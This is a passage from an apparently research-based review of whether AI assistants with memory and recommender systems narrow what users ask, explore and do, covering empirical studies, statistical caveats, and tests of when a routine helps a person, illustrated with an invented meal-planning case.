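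The study measures the total information available from each source across hundreds of requests or dozens of web pages. No ordinary user sends 200 versions of a request or reads 40 pages on a topic. Someone who opens only the first search result may well see fewer different claims than someone who reads one long chatbot answer. To find out whether a particular person's exposure narrowed, an analyst would need a record of what that person saw. Narrower exposure still wouldn't show that the person's behaviour had narrowed.

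Wright and colleagues' models also had no information about the person asking. The best evidence on how memory affects answers comes from the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, in which assistants with memory often gave ten answers that amounted to a single suggestion. Tan and colleagues also gave models the user's entire conversation history instead of extracts chosen by a memory system. With the full history, the entropy of the answers was on average only 2% higher than with no history. The five memory systems lowered it by between 22% and 47%.

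Giving a model information about the user is therefore not enough to narrow its answers. A likely explanation is that the full history mixes the relevant preference in with dozens of unrelated conversations, while a memory system retrieves it and places it next to the question. Developers may be able to avoid some of the narrowing by changing how memory works, without giving up personalisation.

### Do narrow answers lead to narrow questions?

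Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, analysed 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 to look for a link between the answers people get and the questions they ask next. When the diversity of a response was one standard deviation higher, the diversity of the user's next message was 0.50% higher on average, after controlling for the diversity of the user's current message. They say this reveals a feedback loop between ChatGPT's outputs and people's exploration.

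A shared topic could produce the same result. Each message's diversity score appears to be its distance from the average message in an embedding, since a single message can't be varied the way a month of dinners can. A "diverse" message is therefore an unusual one. If someone asks about medieval falconry, ChatGPT's response will be about falconry and the next question probably will be too, so both will be far from the average. Controlling for the current message removes only part of this effect, because a message such as "what about the second one?" doesn't reveal the topic.

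The association is also small and covers only the next turn. A harmful loop would need narrow answers to lead to narrower questions, those questions to lead to narrower answers, and the effect to build up over many conversations. A better test would randomly assign some users a response that covers several approaches and others a response of equal length that covers one, then compare what they ask next.

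Yu and colleagues also found that the diversity of users' messages fell by 4.6% between the start of a conversation and the 70th turn. Few conversations last that long, and those that do may differ from the rest, which could explain part of the fall. If role-playing games last longest and their messages resemble one another, the average will fall even though no user has changed. Messages may also become more alike because people ask follow-up questions to understand a subject properly. An analyst could get better evidence of narrowing by tracking how varied one person's opening messages are from month to month, because those messages don't follow an earlier answer in the conversation.

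The same study's more optimistic claim is also weak. Yu and colleagues classified 79% of messages as ones a search engine couldn't have answered, and found that these covered a broader range than the rest. But they measured each group's range by its most extreme message, and a group nearly four times as large will tend to contain a more extreme one. When they used the 95th percentile instead, which depends much less on group size, they reported the same value for both groups.

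### What people do on the web after adopting a chatbot

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied how people's web browsing changed when they started using language models. They used records from Comscore, which tracks a panel of US internet users, to identify 4,394 people who started between August 2023 and January 2024. They compared each person's browsing in the 12 weeks before and after starting with that of people who hadn't yet started. The number of different websites people visited each week, excluding search engines and chatbots, rose when they started. The rise shrank over time but remained for several weeks. Visits to search engines also rose, but only briefly.

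This result counts against the idea that chatbots generally keep people from exploring the web, but it doesn't establish that they cause people to explore more. As Gholami and colleagues point out, someone may start using a chatbot because she has a complicated task, such as planning a move abroad, which would have taken her to many new websites anyway. Their definition of adoption may add to the problem because it required three consecutive weeks of use, which means every adopter was online in each of those weeks. They controlled for visits to email sites as a sign of general activity, but that may not remove the whole difference.

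The measure is also limited because a count of websites usually rises with the amount of browsing, and this one leaves out everything the person reads inside the chatbot.

In a second dataset, Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 people. Those who used chatbots visited about 21 websites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17 in sessions with only a search engine, and six in sessions with only a chatbot. The low figure for chatbot-only sessions may not indicate narrowing, because those sessions were also shorter. After the researchers accounted for session length and compared sessions by the same person, chatbot-only sessions no longer differed significantly from search-only sessions, while combined sessions still included about two more websites. People choose their tools to suit the task, so the adjusted figures may still reflect different tasks.

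The Yu and Gholami findings are compatible because someone can ask a chatbot increasingly specific questions within one conversation and still visit more websites over the week. Neither study isolates the effect of personalisation.

A chatbot's design may affect the diversity of what people explore as much as whether they use one at all. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports a small experiment with about 28 people, in which participants explored an average of 7.4 content categories when the AI opened the conversation, 4.1 when they had to start it themselves, and 2.8 with an ordinary feed. The entropy of what they explored rose by 1.24 bits when the AI spoke first and by 0.43 bits when the participants did. Because the AI prompted the wider exploration, the result isn't evidence that people would explore more by themselves.

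### Assistants with memory

No longitudinal or randomised study of an assistant with memory appears to have measured whether the range of what its users do, seek or consider narrows. Researchers ran relevant trials in 2026 but measured other outcomes.

The largest study is *Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and 992 of them completed a conversation about relationships on each of five days. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. People came to feel closer to their chatbot and find it more useful over the five days, but personalisation made no significant difference to either trend. A study of only the chatbot with memory could have wrongly attributed both trends to its memory.

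Two of the results are indirectly relevant to narrowing. In a task at the end, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average than the control group. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, and they didn't accept significantly more impossible suggestions. Over the five days, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, both with the memory chatbot and with the unpersonalised one. If that lasted, they could end up seeking help from fewer sources. But memory can't explain the fall, because it also occurred without memory, and since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether chatbots caused it.

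Smaller studies leave the same gap. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion chatbot with memory for 14 days. Their opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks, while their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly. Shorter messages could mean that people had less to say or that the chatbot needed less explanation. They would also make an embedding-based diversity score harder to compare between the first week and the second. *MemUse* (2026) compared versions of an assistant among 29 people and found that memory made a negligible difference to their satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor measure of range because someone can be equally happy with a wide or a narrow range of suggestions.

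A trial that measured narrowing directly would not need to be much larger than Akbulut and colleagues'. Suppose memory reduced the variety of people's actions by 0.18 standard deviations, the size of the psychological difference between people and the personalised agent in Matz and colleagues' second study. Detecting this with 80% probability would take about 480 people in each group, or about 230 if the researchers adjusted for earlier scores that correlated at 0.72 with later ones. Akbulut and colleagues had about 330 per group, but they assigned the topic of every conversation, so it would be impossible to tell even from their full logs what people would have chosen to ask about. To measure narrowing, researchers would have to let people choose their own topics, record what they did before they had the assistant, and run the trial for months instead of five days.

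## Deciding whether routine helps or harms the person

A system can narrow what someone does and still leave her better off, because exploring less is sometimes the right choice.

### When exploring less is right

Suppose someone's usual restaurant is worth 7 points a visit. A new one has a 20% chance of being worth 9 and an 80% chance of being worth 4. For a single evening the usual restaurant is better, since the new one is worth only 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on average. But she can try the new one once and then keep going to whichever is better. With n visits left, the first yields 5 on average and each later visit yields 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4, for a total of

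5 + 7.4(n − 1) = 7.4n − 2.4.

If she has n visits left, staying with her usual restaurant gives her 7n points. Trying the new one is better on average only if n is more than 6. With 20 visits left, trying it gains her an average of 5.6 points, but there is a four in five chance that she has a poor evening and goes back to her usual restaurant.

If several such restaurants open, she should keep trying them until she finds one worth 9 or has only six visits left. Once she finds one worth 9, she should stop, because none of the others can beat it. Her novelty rate will then be zero, but she will lose nothing by no longer trying new restaurants.

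The answer changes if restaurants or tastes change. If good restaurants soon lose their cooks, a discovery is worth less. She loses 2 points on average on the first visit and gains 0.4 on each later one, so a discovery has to last for more than five further visits to justify the trial, however long she stays in town. But change also makes her old knowledge less reliable. If her usual restaurant gets worse, or she tires of it, and it is now worth 6, trying the new one is worthwhile with only three visits left. Her routine can therefore go from right to wrong without any change in the log of her visits.

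A good recommender also makes a new restaurant more likely to be good. If the restaurants it suggests have a 50% chance of being worth 9 to her, trying one is worthwhile even with only two visits left. Accurate personalisation should therefore lower the expected loss from exploring.

### What people gain and lose from routine

Routine saves effort. If planning a new dinner takes Marta 20 minutes and planning a familiar one takes five, four familiar dinners a week save her an hour. Repetition also builds skill, which raises the standard a new option has to meet. If practice has raised her usual dish from 7 points to 8, a new dish with the same odds as the restaurant is worth trying only if she has more than 16 dinners left, assuming she wouldn't get better at the new dish too. Some health routines, such as taking a medicine at the same hour, work only if people repeat them. Finally, someone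 may narrow her range to pursue a goal, as Marta might by cooking a lot of Japanese food to get good at it.

The most obvious harm of routine is missing something better. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters to try new routes. The strike led to lasting changes in how people travelled, and the researchers concluded that a significant fraction of commuters had not been using their best route. Commuters repeat the same journey hundreds of times a year, so by the restaurant calculation even a small improvement would have justified trying another route.

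The strike is useful evidence about cause because commuters didn't choose when to experiment. A lasting change of route could still reflect a new habit rather than an improvement. But the effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that people had been relying on a misleading map and learned something from the detour. The researchers also argue that the effort of searching alone can't explain why people hadn't found better routes sooner.

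Other harms appear only when something goes wrong. Marta may lose the ability to plan a week of meals, which matters little until she has to. She may come to depend on one company, which could then raise its price or close. Her routine may also be fragile. If all four of her regular dinners need ingredients from one shop and the shop shuts, she has to start again, whereas someone with 12 regular dinners might lose four. None of these harms would show up in an ordinary month of her log.

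### Variety and happiness

In *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*, Heller, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked the phones of 122 young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months. Every other day, participants rated how happy, excited, strong, relaxed and attentive they felt. The researchers calculated an entropy for each day from the share of time a person spent at each location. Participants felt better on days with higher entropy (B = 0.79, p = 0.014), after adjustment for distance travelled, day of the week and weather. The researchers found no link between entropy and negative feelings such as being upset or nervous.

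The effect was very small. Converting the test statistic gives a partial correlation of about 0.04, so variety accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in mood. The number of new places a person visited that day was more closely linked to mood, with a partial correlation of about 0.08. When the researchers included both measures, only the number of new places had a significant positive link with mood. "New" meant not yet visited during the study, so people had probably been to some of these places before it began.

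It is unclear whether visiting new places improves mood. People who visited more new places felt better the next day, but feeling better also predicted visiting more new places the next day. Something else, such as a visit from a friend, could cause both. Another phone-tracking study, *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations Between Global Positioning System Mobility and Ecological Momentary Assessment*, found that changes in location entropy didn't significantly predict mood in patients with bipolar disorder or major depression, or in the whole sample. Patients did report more depressed mood and fatigue on days when they spent more time at home than the day before. Leaving the house may therefore matter more than how many places someone goes.

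Experiments give better evidence about cause. Etkin and Mogilner (2016), in *Does Variety Among Activities Increase Happiness?*, randomly assigned 131 people to spend a day doing many different things, doing many similar things, or living as they normally would. In a separate experiment, 84 people received one of the first two instructions for an hour. Afterwards, participants rated how happy and satisfied they felt from 1 to 7.

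| Period | Different things | Similar things | As normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 6.07 | 5.02 | 5.23 |
| An hour | 5.17 | 5.83 | – |

Etkin and Mogilner found that variety raised happiness by about 0.8 standard deviations over a day and lowered it by about 0.5 over an hour. In later experiments that asked people to recall either different or similar activities, the effect changed direction when the period recalled was between six and 12 hours long. For the past month, people who recalled different activities scored 5.07 on happiness and those who recalled similar ones scored 4.58. Etkin and Mogilner explain the reversal by showing that variety made a day feel more stimulating but made an hour feel less productive. They also cite Staats and Gino, who found that workers given more varied tasks within a short period got less done.

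The comparison most relevant to narrowing is between people who did similar things and people who had a normal day. Those who did similar things reported less variety (2.67 versus 3.89 on a seven-point scale), but their happiness was only 0.21 points lower, which wasn't statistically significant. Adding variety to an ordinary day made people happier, but there was no clear evidence that removing it made them less happy. With only about 44 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. It also lasted only one day, whereas a system that narrows someone's life does so over months.

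The spacing of repetition probably matters too. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) found in three experiments that people who consumed things continuously preferred variety even to repeating something they liked better. This preference reversed when consumption was more spread out. Marta might tire of cassoulet every night but still prefer it every Sunday to trying something else.

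Okabe-Miyamoto, Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2021), in *Is variety the spice of happiness?*, found that among over 200,000 people trying to become happier, happiness exercises were less effective for those who varied them more. But people who get little from one exercise have a reason to try another, so poor results may have caused the variety.

### Routine, meaning and health

Psychologists Samantha Heintzelman and Laura King have studied whether routine helps life feel meaningful. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Everyday Routines Make Life Feel More Meaningful*, they had people complete five mazes. For some participants, all the mazes had similar solutions, so a habit formed. Because the researchers assigned the repetition, the experiment can provide evidence of causation, but only for an artificial habit lasting a few minutes.

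The later paper *Leveraging the Experience Sampling Method to Study Meaning in Everyday Life* describes two studies, of 93 and 97 people, in which participants reported what they were doing at various moments. The more routine an activity was, the more meaningful life felt at that moment, even after accounting for whether the activity involved relationships, goals or helping others. The researchers didn't assign these routines, so the link may arise because people build routines around activities they already find meaningful.

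These findings don't contradict the results on variety, because happiness and meaning are different outcomes. A person could enjoy a varied Saturday more than her regular Sunday lunch but find the lunch more meaningful. An analyst who measures only happiness or only meaning could reach a one-sided conclusion about the routine.

Some of the largest studies of routine and health concern sleep. In *Sleep regularity is a stronger predictor of mortality risk than sleep duration*, Windred, Burns and colleagues (2023) analysed a week of data from motion sensors worn by 60,977 people in the UK, whose average age was 63. They scored how often each person was in the same state, asleep or awake, at times 24 hours apart. A score of 100 means an identical pattern every day and zero means a random one. They followed participants for an average of 6.3 years, during which 1,859 died.

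About 4.6% of the least regular fifth of sleepers died, compared with 2.4% of the most regular fifth. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity, the hazard ratio was 0.52, meaning that the most regular sleepers died at about half the rate of the least regular. It rose to 0.70 when they also adjusted for factors such as physical activity, income, smoking and shift work, which suggests that these factors explain part of the difference. The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, for example if irregular sleep makes people less active. Windred and colleagues therefore think the true strength of the relationship lies between the two figures.

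*Sleep regularity and mortality* (Cribb, Sha and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from the same UK project. It also found a higher risk of death among irregular sleepers, according to *Another benefit of regular sleep* (Huang, 2023). Because the data overlap, this is a check on the analysis more than independent confirmation. The pattern was less clear in another cohort, described in *The impact of sleep health on cardiovascular and all-cause mortality*. People who slept irregularly for less than seven hours had a hazard ratio of 1.28 compared with regular sleepers who got seven to eight hours. For irregular sleepers who got seven to eight hours, the unadjusted ratio was 1.10 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.33), so regularity may have made no difference to them.

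Poor sleep can cause illness, but illness can also disrupt sleep. Windred and colleagues acknowledge that irregular sleep may be both a cause and a marker of early death. Phillips and Steven (2026), in *Perspective*, agree that nobody yet knows how far such relationships are causal, though Phillips also worked on the 2023 study. The sleep findings also concern the timing of people's activities rather than their variety. They could support reminding Marta to go to bed at eleven, but not showing her the same six recipes.

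### When users stop benefiting from novelty

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, tried to find the point at which more novelty stops helping a user. They used past film ratings from 6,040 people and listening records from 1,000, and had four recommenders generate lists. They calculated how varied each list was and checked whether it contained the item the user chose next, which was their main measure of benefit. They sorted the lists from least to most varied, divided them into levels, and looked for the first level at which the lists didn't contain the user's next choice more often than before. They call this point exploration saturation.

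Hit rates often levelled off, fluctuated or fell as the lists became more varied. People with short histories reached saturation earlier, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that systems should adjust the amount of exploration to the user.

The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. None of the people saw the lists, so the hit rate measures how well a recommender predicted choices people made without its help. A list that included someone's future favourite band would count as a miss unless she was already about to play that band. Ayiku and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture users' experience.

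The difference between short and long histories could also be an artefact of the number of lists. Suppose variety has no effect and every list has a 10% chance of a hit. If a user has two lists at each level, her hit rate will fail to rise from one level to the next about 84% of the time, usually because both rates are zero. With 200 lists at each level, it will fail to rise about 53% of the time. People with short histories would then appear to reach saturation sooner even if everyone responded to variety in the same way. The restaurant calculation suggests the opposite, since newcomers have the most left to learn and often the most time to use what they learn.

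A better study would randomly assign people to several levels of novelty and ask them months later what they had gained. It would also need to record who left, because newcomers who give up after a few bad suggestions can't benefit from later ones.

### Why clicks do not settle the question

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender with 22 people for 53 days. Users could switch between standard personalised lists and diversified ones, in which 60% of the content came from varied genres. They clicked on 65.37% of the standard recommendations and 62.07% of the diversified ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have the choice.

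The difference of 3.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the two modes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 8 points, and it would probably be wider after accounting for repeated clicks by the same people. Participants also chose when to switch modes. Someone who turned on the diversified list because nothing appealed to her that evening would have clicked less on any list. Average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5, but the paper doesn't report it separately for each mode.

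Even a large and certain difference in clicks wouldn't show which list was better for people. A click reflects what someone expected to like before she watched the film, and it doesn't measure the value of what she learns. In the restaurant example, the usual place is the better bet on any single evening, so a system that maximises immediate acceptance will recommend it every time. With 20 visits left, a person who follows those recommendations scores 5.6 points lower on average than if she tried the new place once.

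A higher click rate for diversified lists wouldn't have shown that they were good for users either. People may click on odd or surprising titles out of curiosity, then abandon the films after ten minutes.

### Five tests of a routine

Five tests give better evidence, and they work whether the person built the routine herself or a system encouraged it.

**Informed endorsement.** Marta needs to know the pattern and the alternatives before she can endorse her routine, so asking whether she likes the assistant isn't enough. The analyst could tell her that bean dishes rose from 40% to 80% of her dinners in a year, and show her some recipes that fit her budget but never appeared. People tend to favour what they already have, so it helps to begin by showing her two unlabelled monthly menus, her own and a more varied one, and asking which she would rather cook from next month. The analyst can then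 tell her which is hers and ask whether that changes her answer.

The routine should serve a goal that the person still holds and has stated, preferably before anyone examined her log. If Marta wants less salt, the analyst can check whether her dinners contain less. The goal should also explain why her range is so narrow. If the app has 40 low-salt recipes that suit her and shows her only ten, her goal explains why salty dishes are missing, but not why the other 30 recipes are.

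**Ease of leaving.** The analyst can ask a group of users to change a routine, for example by switching to fish for two weeks, and record how many succeed, how long it takes them and what they lose. If Marta would have to re-enter years of allergies and preferences to use another app, her decision to stay is weak evidence that she likes this one. The app also shouldn't automatically go back to suggesting her old dinners once she stops asking for fish. An easy exit is of little use to someone who has forgotten that other dinners exist, so the analyst should check whether Marta knows she can change.

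**Retained ability to choose unaided.** To test this, Marta could plan a week of dinners without the assistant. Someone who doesn't know when she made each plan could then compare it with one from before she started using the app. Rejecting bad suggestions is a related but separate skill. Losing a skill isn't always harmful. For example, few drivers mind that they couldn't start a car with a hand crank. The loss matters if Marta would need the skill when the service failed, or if she values it for its own sake.

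**Good results by a measure other than engagement** suggest that a routine is helping. Suitable measures include blood pressure, food spending, time spent cooking and how someone rates the past three months. The analyst should choose the measure before seeing the data and needs a comparison condition, since Marta's blood pressure may have fallen because of a new medicine. A rating given straight after dinner is a weaker measure because, like a click, it reflects how much she enjoyed one evening and not what she missed.

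A routine may pass some of these tests and fail others. A system that reminds someone when to take each of her eight medicines may produce excellent results and serve her goal, even though she could no longer manage the schedule unaided. She might reasonably accept that if she has a printed copy in case her phone breaks.

### When preferences adapt to what is available

An old philosophical objection to informed endorsement is that people may come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. These preferences form without the person intending it, unlike those that come from deliberately training oneself to want less. If the assistant stopped offering fish and Marta gradually stopped wanting it, her approval of bean dishes might be partly a result of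 the narrowing it is supposed to excuse.

Martha Nussbaum developed the objection in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in India who lacked reliable clean water and had not considered their condition unhealthy or unjust until they learned that life could be different. She argued that satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, and proposed asking what people are able to do and be. On this view, an analyst should examine Marta's option set and abilities even if she says she is content.

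The usual reply is that setting aside what people say they want is paternalistic. It treats them as unable to judge their own lives and substitutes the judgement of someone who often knows less about those lives. The objection to adapted preferences could also rule out too much, because all preferences adapt to something, such as upbringing, climate or food prices. If adaptation alone disqualified a preference, Marta's love of her grandmother's recipes wouldn't count either.

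Nussbaum tried to meet this concern by making capabilities the political goal, so that people have real opportunities and remain free not to use them. Someone with enough food may still choose to fast. A meal-planning assistant would likewise make fish easy for Marta to find and cook without requiring her to eat it. Nussbaum's cases also involve severe deprivation, so they give much less reason to doubt what Marta says about dinner than what someone says about an assistant that has gradually replaced her friends or doctor.

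An analyst can test for adaptation without overruling anyone. With Marta's consent, the assistant could offer a broader range of recipes for two months, and she could answer the same question about her routine before and after. If she tries the fish and still prefers beans, lack of access no longer explains her preference. If many users approve of their routines beforehand but want to change them afterwards, their original approval was weak evidence. The later answers may have adapted to the new menu, so they aren't a pure record of what people want, but they come from people with recent experience of both menus.

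Consent matters even though forced experiments can work. Willems, commenting on the London strike for the University of Cambridge, suggested that if people generally experiment too little, constraints may benefit them in the long run. A developer could use the same argument to impose variety on users. But the strike also disrupted the journeys of commuters who were already on their best route, and trying a new restaurant typically leads to a poor meal. Users differ in how many visits they have left and how much they mind a bad meal, and they usually know more about both than the developer does.

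If Marta knows the pattern, has tried the alternatives, can easily leave, and still wants beans, the analyst has little basis for calling her preference a mistake. Overriding it would require some other reason, such as serious harm to her health or to someone else.

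## Combining the measures into a judgement

An analyst who looks at a log before deciding what to measure will usually find some measure that fell. In the steps below, the analyst therefore makes the choices that the data could influence before looking at the data.

1. State the suspected harm in a form that could turn out to be false. "The assistant makes people dull" can't be tested, but "since installing the assistant, people cook fewer cuisines, find fewer new dishes themselves, and would object if they knew" can.
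2. Choose the measures, the comparison condition and the smallest change worth acting on, and write them down with a date. For the claim above, the measures could be the effective number of cuisines, self-initiated novelties and informed endorsement. The comparison could be people on a waiting list for the assistant.
3. Collect a baseline, if possible from before the person had the system. One earlier period isn't enough, because it can't show how much her range varies from month to month or whether it was already falling. A baseline from her second year with the assistant would include whatever the assistant did in the first.
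4. Measure both groups over the same dates, several times. Barlacchi and colleagues, whose two comparisons disagreed, recommend comparing people both at the end and over time.
5. Check the cause, using the comparison condition chosen in step 2.
6. Apply the five tests of benefit to people whose range fell and to some whose range didn't. If half of each group can no longer plan a week of dinners, the narrowing probably isn't the reason.
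7. Decide whether to leave the system alone, investigate further or change it.

These decisions need different amounts of evidence. Leaving the system alone is reasonable if the change in behaviour is too small to matter or the routine passes the tests. If the change looks large but its cause or value is unclear, the analyst should investigate. Modifying the system requires good evidence of harm, unless the modification takes so little effort and is so easy to reverse that waiting would do more harm than making it unnecessarily. Adding a button for unfamiliar recipes meets that condition, but making variety compulsory doesn't.

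Any change meant to reduce narrowing also needs testing. Tan and colleagues tried simple user-side interventions to make assistants with memory give more varied answers, but these didn't close the gap. Advising people to ask for more variety may therefore achieve little if the developer doesn't change the memory system.

### Why no single score or threshold will do

If a company combines the measures into one "openness score", a gain on one can hide a loss on another. In Matz and colleagues' second study, the personalised agent's picks were 0.74 standard deviations less popular than people's own choices, which made people more distinctive, but the picks were also 0.18 standard deviations less psychologically diverse. An average of the two would show an improvement of 0.28, although each person's range had shrunk. Even two measures of diversity may be almost unrelated, as topical and psychological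 diversity were in the first study, with a correlation of −0.06.

A score taken at one level can also miss narrowing at another. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated recommenders that represent each product as a sequence of codes and generate recommendations code by code. Over 15 rounds of feedback, these recommenders generally kept simulated users' exposure broader than older recommenders did. But the codes they generated could still become more concentrated, which a measure of exposure alone wouldn't detect.

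Similarly, Feng and colleagues describe a parent who likes high-protein food and asks an assistant for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. The assistant proposes five dishes, including chicken and vegetable rolls and a tofu stew. Counting by dish gives an effective number of 5, but all five dishes follow the parent's preference for protein.

A universal threshold, such as "at least five effective options", fails because the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories and how long the measurement window is. It also ignores where the person or system started. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the entropy of GPT-6-Sol's answers fell 30%, from 1.46 bits without memory to 1.02 with the MemoryOS memory system. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.76 bits without memory. A minimum of 0.9 bits would therefore pass GPT-6-Sol even after memory had narrowed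 its answers, but fail Gemini 3.7 Flash with no memory of its user. *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes a minimum diversity for each user's recommendations, but leaves the right value to future experiments.

### Setting the smallest change worth acting on

The analyst can instead set a threshold for the change in a particular use. For example, the analyst could show users pairs of monthly menus that differ by known amounts and ask whether the difference would matter to them. If most people don't mind losing half an effective cuisine but object to losing a whole one, the threshold could be 1.0. It should be lower when the stakes are higher, as with an assistant that influences whom someone asks for help. It should also be lower when the response takes little effort, so a fall of 0.5 might justify a message to the user but not a redesign.

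If the threshold for action is 1.0, the conclusion from an estimated effect of −0.5 depends on its 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −0.8 to −0.2, the assistant probably narrowed people's range, but by too little to act on. If it runs from −1.4 to 0.4, it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to matter. An estimated effect of −1.5 with an interval from −1.9 to −1.1 would be large enough to act on.

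Equivalence testing is a way to show that an effect is too small to matter. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes it as a reversal of the usual test, because the analyst needs positive evidence that the effect lies within a range chosen beforehand. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't provide that evidence.

A significant result also doesn't show that an effect is large enough. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district that won't pay for a reading app unless it raises scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. A trial finds a significant gain (p = 0.034), but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the district still doesn't know whether the gain reaches its minimum.

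In their trial of chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues chose 0.30 standard deviations as their smallest effect of interest and used it to plan the sample size. A threshold in standard deviations is convenient when a scale has no natural unit. It is harder to defend for a number of cuisines, because 0.30 standard deviations means 0.45 cuisines in a group with a standard deviation of 1.5 and 0.9 cuisines in a group with a standard deviation of 3.

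### Patterns with more than one explanation

Several measures together can suggest an explanation that no single measure could support. Most combinations also have a plausible rival explanation, so the table includes an observation that would help distinguish the two.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Rival reading | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity, rapid adaptation | She has settled tastes and can change them | The system moves her quickly from one narrow set to another | How varied her suggestions and dinners are after a change |
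| High diversity, no self-initiated novelty | The system supplies the variety and she has stopped looking | It suggests new dishes before she has a chance to find them | Whether she looks for new dishes in randomly chosen weeks without suggestions |
| Few overrides, poor rejection of bad suggestions | She accepts suggestions out of habit | She notices the bad ones, but objecting is too much work | Whether she rejects more of them when it takes one tap |
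| Many overrides, varied suggestions | The system offers unfamiliar things and she selects from them | Her profile is wrong or out of date | Whether the rejected items are new to her or fit an old preference |
| Wide exposure, narrow actions | She knows what she likes | The unfamiliar items are poor or hard to find | Whether she picks more of them when good ones appear at the top |
| Same diversity, fewer self-initiated actions | The assistant saves her effort | She is losing the ability to choose without it | How well she plans a week unaided |
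| Equal falls with and without the system | Season, prices or another shared cause | The system also affects the comparison group | Whether people with no contact with its users narrow as much |

The pattern in the first row is the easiest to misjudge, because low diversity and the ability to change are both matters of degree. *PersonaAct* (2026), an audit of short-video platforms with simulated users, therefore measures them separately, as the breadth and depth of a filter bubble. A feed that shows few kinds of video can still change readily when the user does, and one that shows many kinds can keep returning to the old ones.

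### An invented case: two users with the same fall

Nadia and Owen, the invented users from the section on overrides, use the same meal-planning assistant. Between spring and autumn, the number of effective cuisines falls from 6 to 4 for each of them. It falls from 6 to 5.5 for the comparison group, which doesn't have the assistant.

| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of cuisines | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 |
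| Self-initiated novelties per month | 4 → 4 | 4 → 0 |
| Bad suggestions rejected | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Half-life of the gap between the dinners they want and the dinners they cook | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| View of the routine | Knows the pattern and endorses it | Did not know of the pattern |

Each lost 1.5 more than the comparison group's average, but that difference doesn't measure the assistant's effect on either person. Suppose effective numbers have a standard deviation of 1.5 across people and a correlation of 0.72 between periods, as in the earlier sample-size example. Individual changes then have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.72)), or about 1.1. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 9% of people would lose two or more cuisines without the assistant.

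Nadia's system should be left alone. Her range has narrowed, perhaps partly because of the assistant, but there is no sign that this harms her. She still finds new dishes herself, and when she changes her mind, her dinners soon change too. The main uncertainty is her endorsement, since she may have come to like what the assistant offers. Nine rejections out of ten are also compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 55%, and nobody has asked her to plan a week unaided. The analyst should check again in six months, or earlier if she starts finding fewer new dishes.

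Owen's case needs investigation now. If he were still finding four new dishes a month on average, he would have a month with none only about 2% of the time (e⁻⁴). Six weeks after he changes his mind, half the gap between what he wants and what he cooks remains, compared with less than 2% for Nadia. He also accepts most of the suggestions that don't suit him.

However, these signs aren't independent evidence against the assistant, because one event could explain them all. If Owen had a baby in July, he might stop looking for recipes, accept whatever the assistant proposed and take weeks to change anything. So his routine probably no longer serves him well, but it is much less certain that the assistant is the cause.

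The analyst should show Owen the pattern, ask what else has changed in his life, and offer him a wider list of recipes that he can switch off. With his consent, the analyst could also turn personalisation on and off in randomly ordered blocks. If his range of dinners repeatedly recovers when personalisation is off, the developer should change how the assistant chooses his recipes. If Owen tries the wider list, prefers his old dinners and can plan a week unaided, the verdict becomes the same as Nadia's. He didn't know about the pattern, but that doesn't mean he would have objected to it.

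### What a group average leaves out

Even a perfect randomised trial wouldn't show how the assistant affected Owen. Suppose a trial found that the assistant lowers the effective number of cuisines by 0.5 on average. Every user may have lost 0.5, or a quarter may have lost 2 while the rest lost nothing, or half may have lost 2 while the other half gained 1. Owen could belong to any of these groups.

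A wider spread of individual changes in the treatment group would suggest that the effect differs between people, but it wouldn't identify those who lost most. For example, if a quarter of users lost 2, regardless of how their cooking would otherwise have changed, the standard deviation of individual changes would rise from about 1.1 to 1.4.

Psychiatry has the same problem. According to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average. But when researchers tracked 30 people individually, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person.

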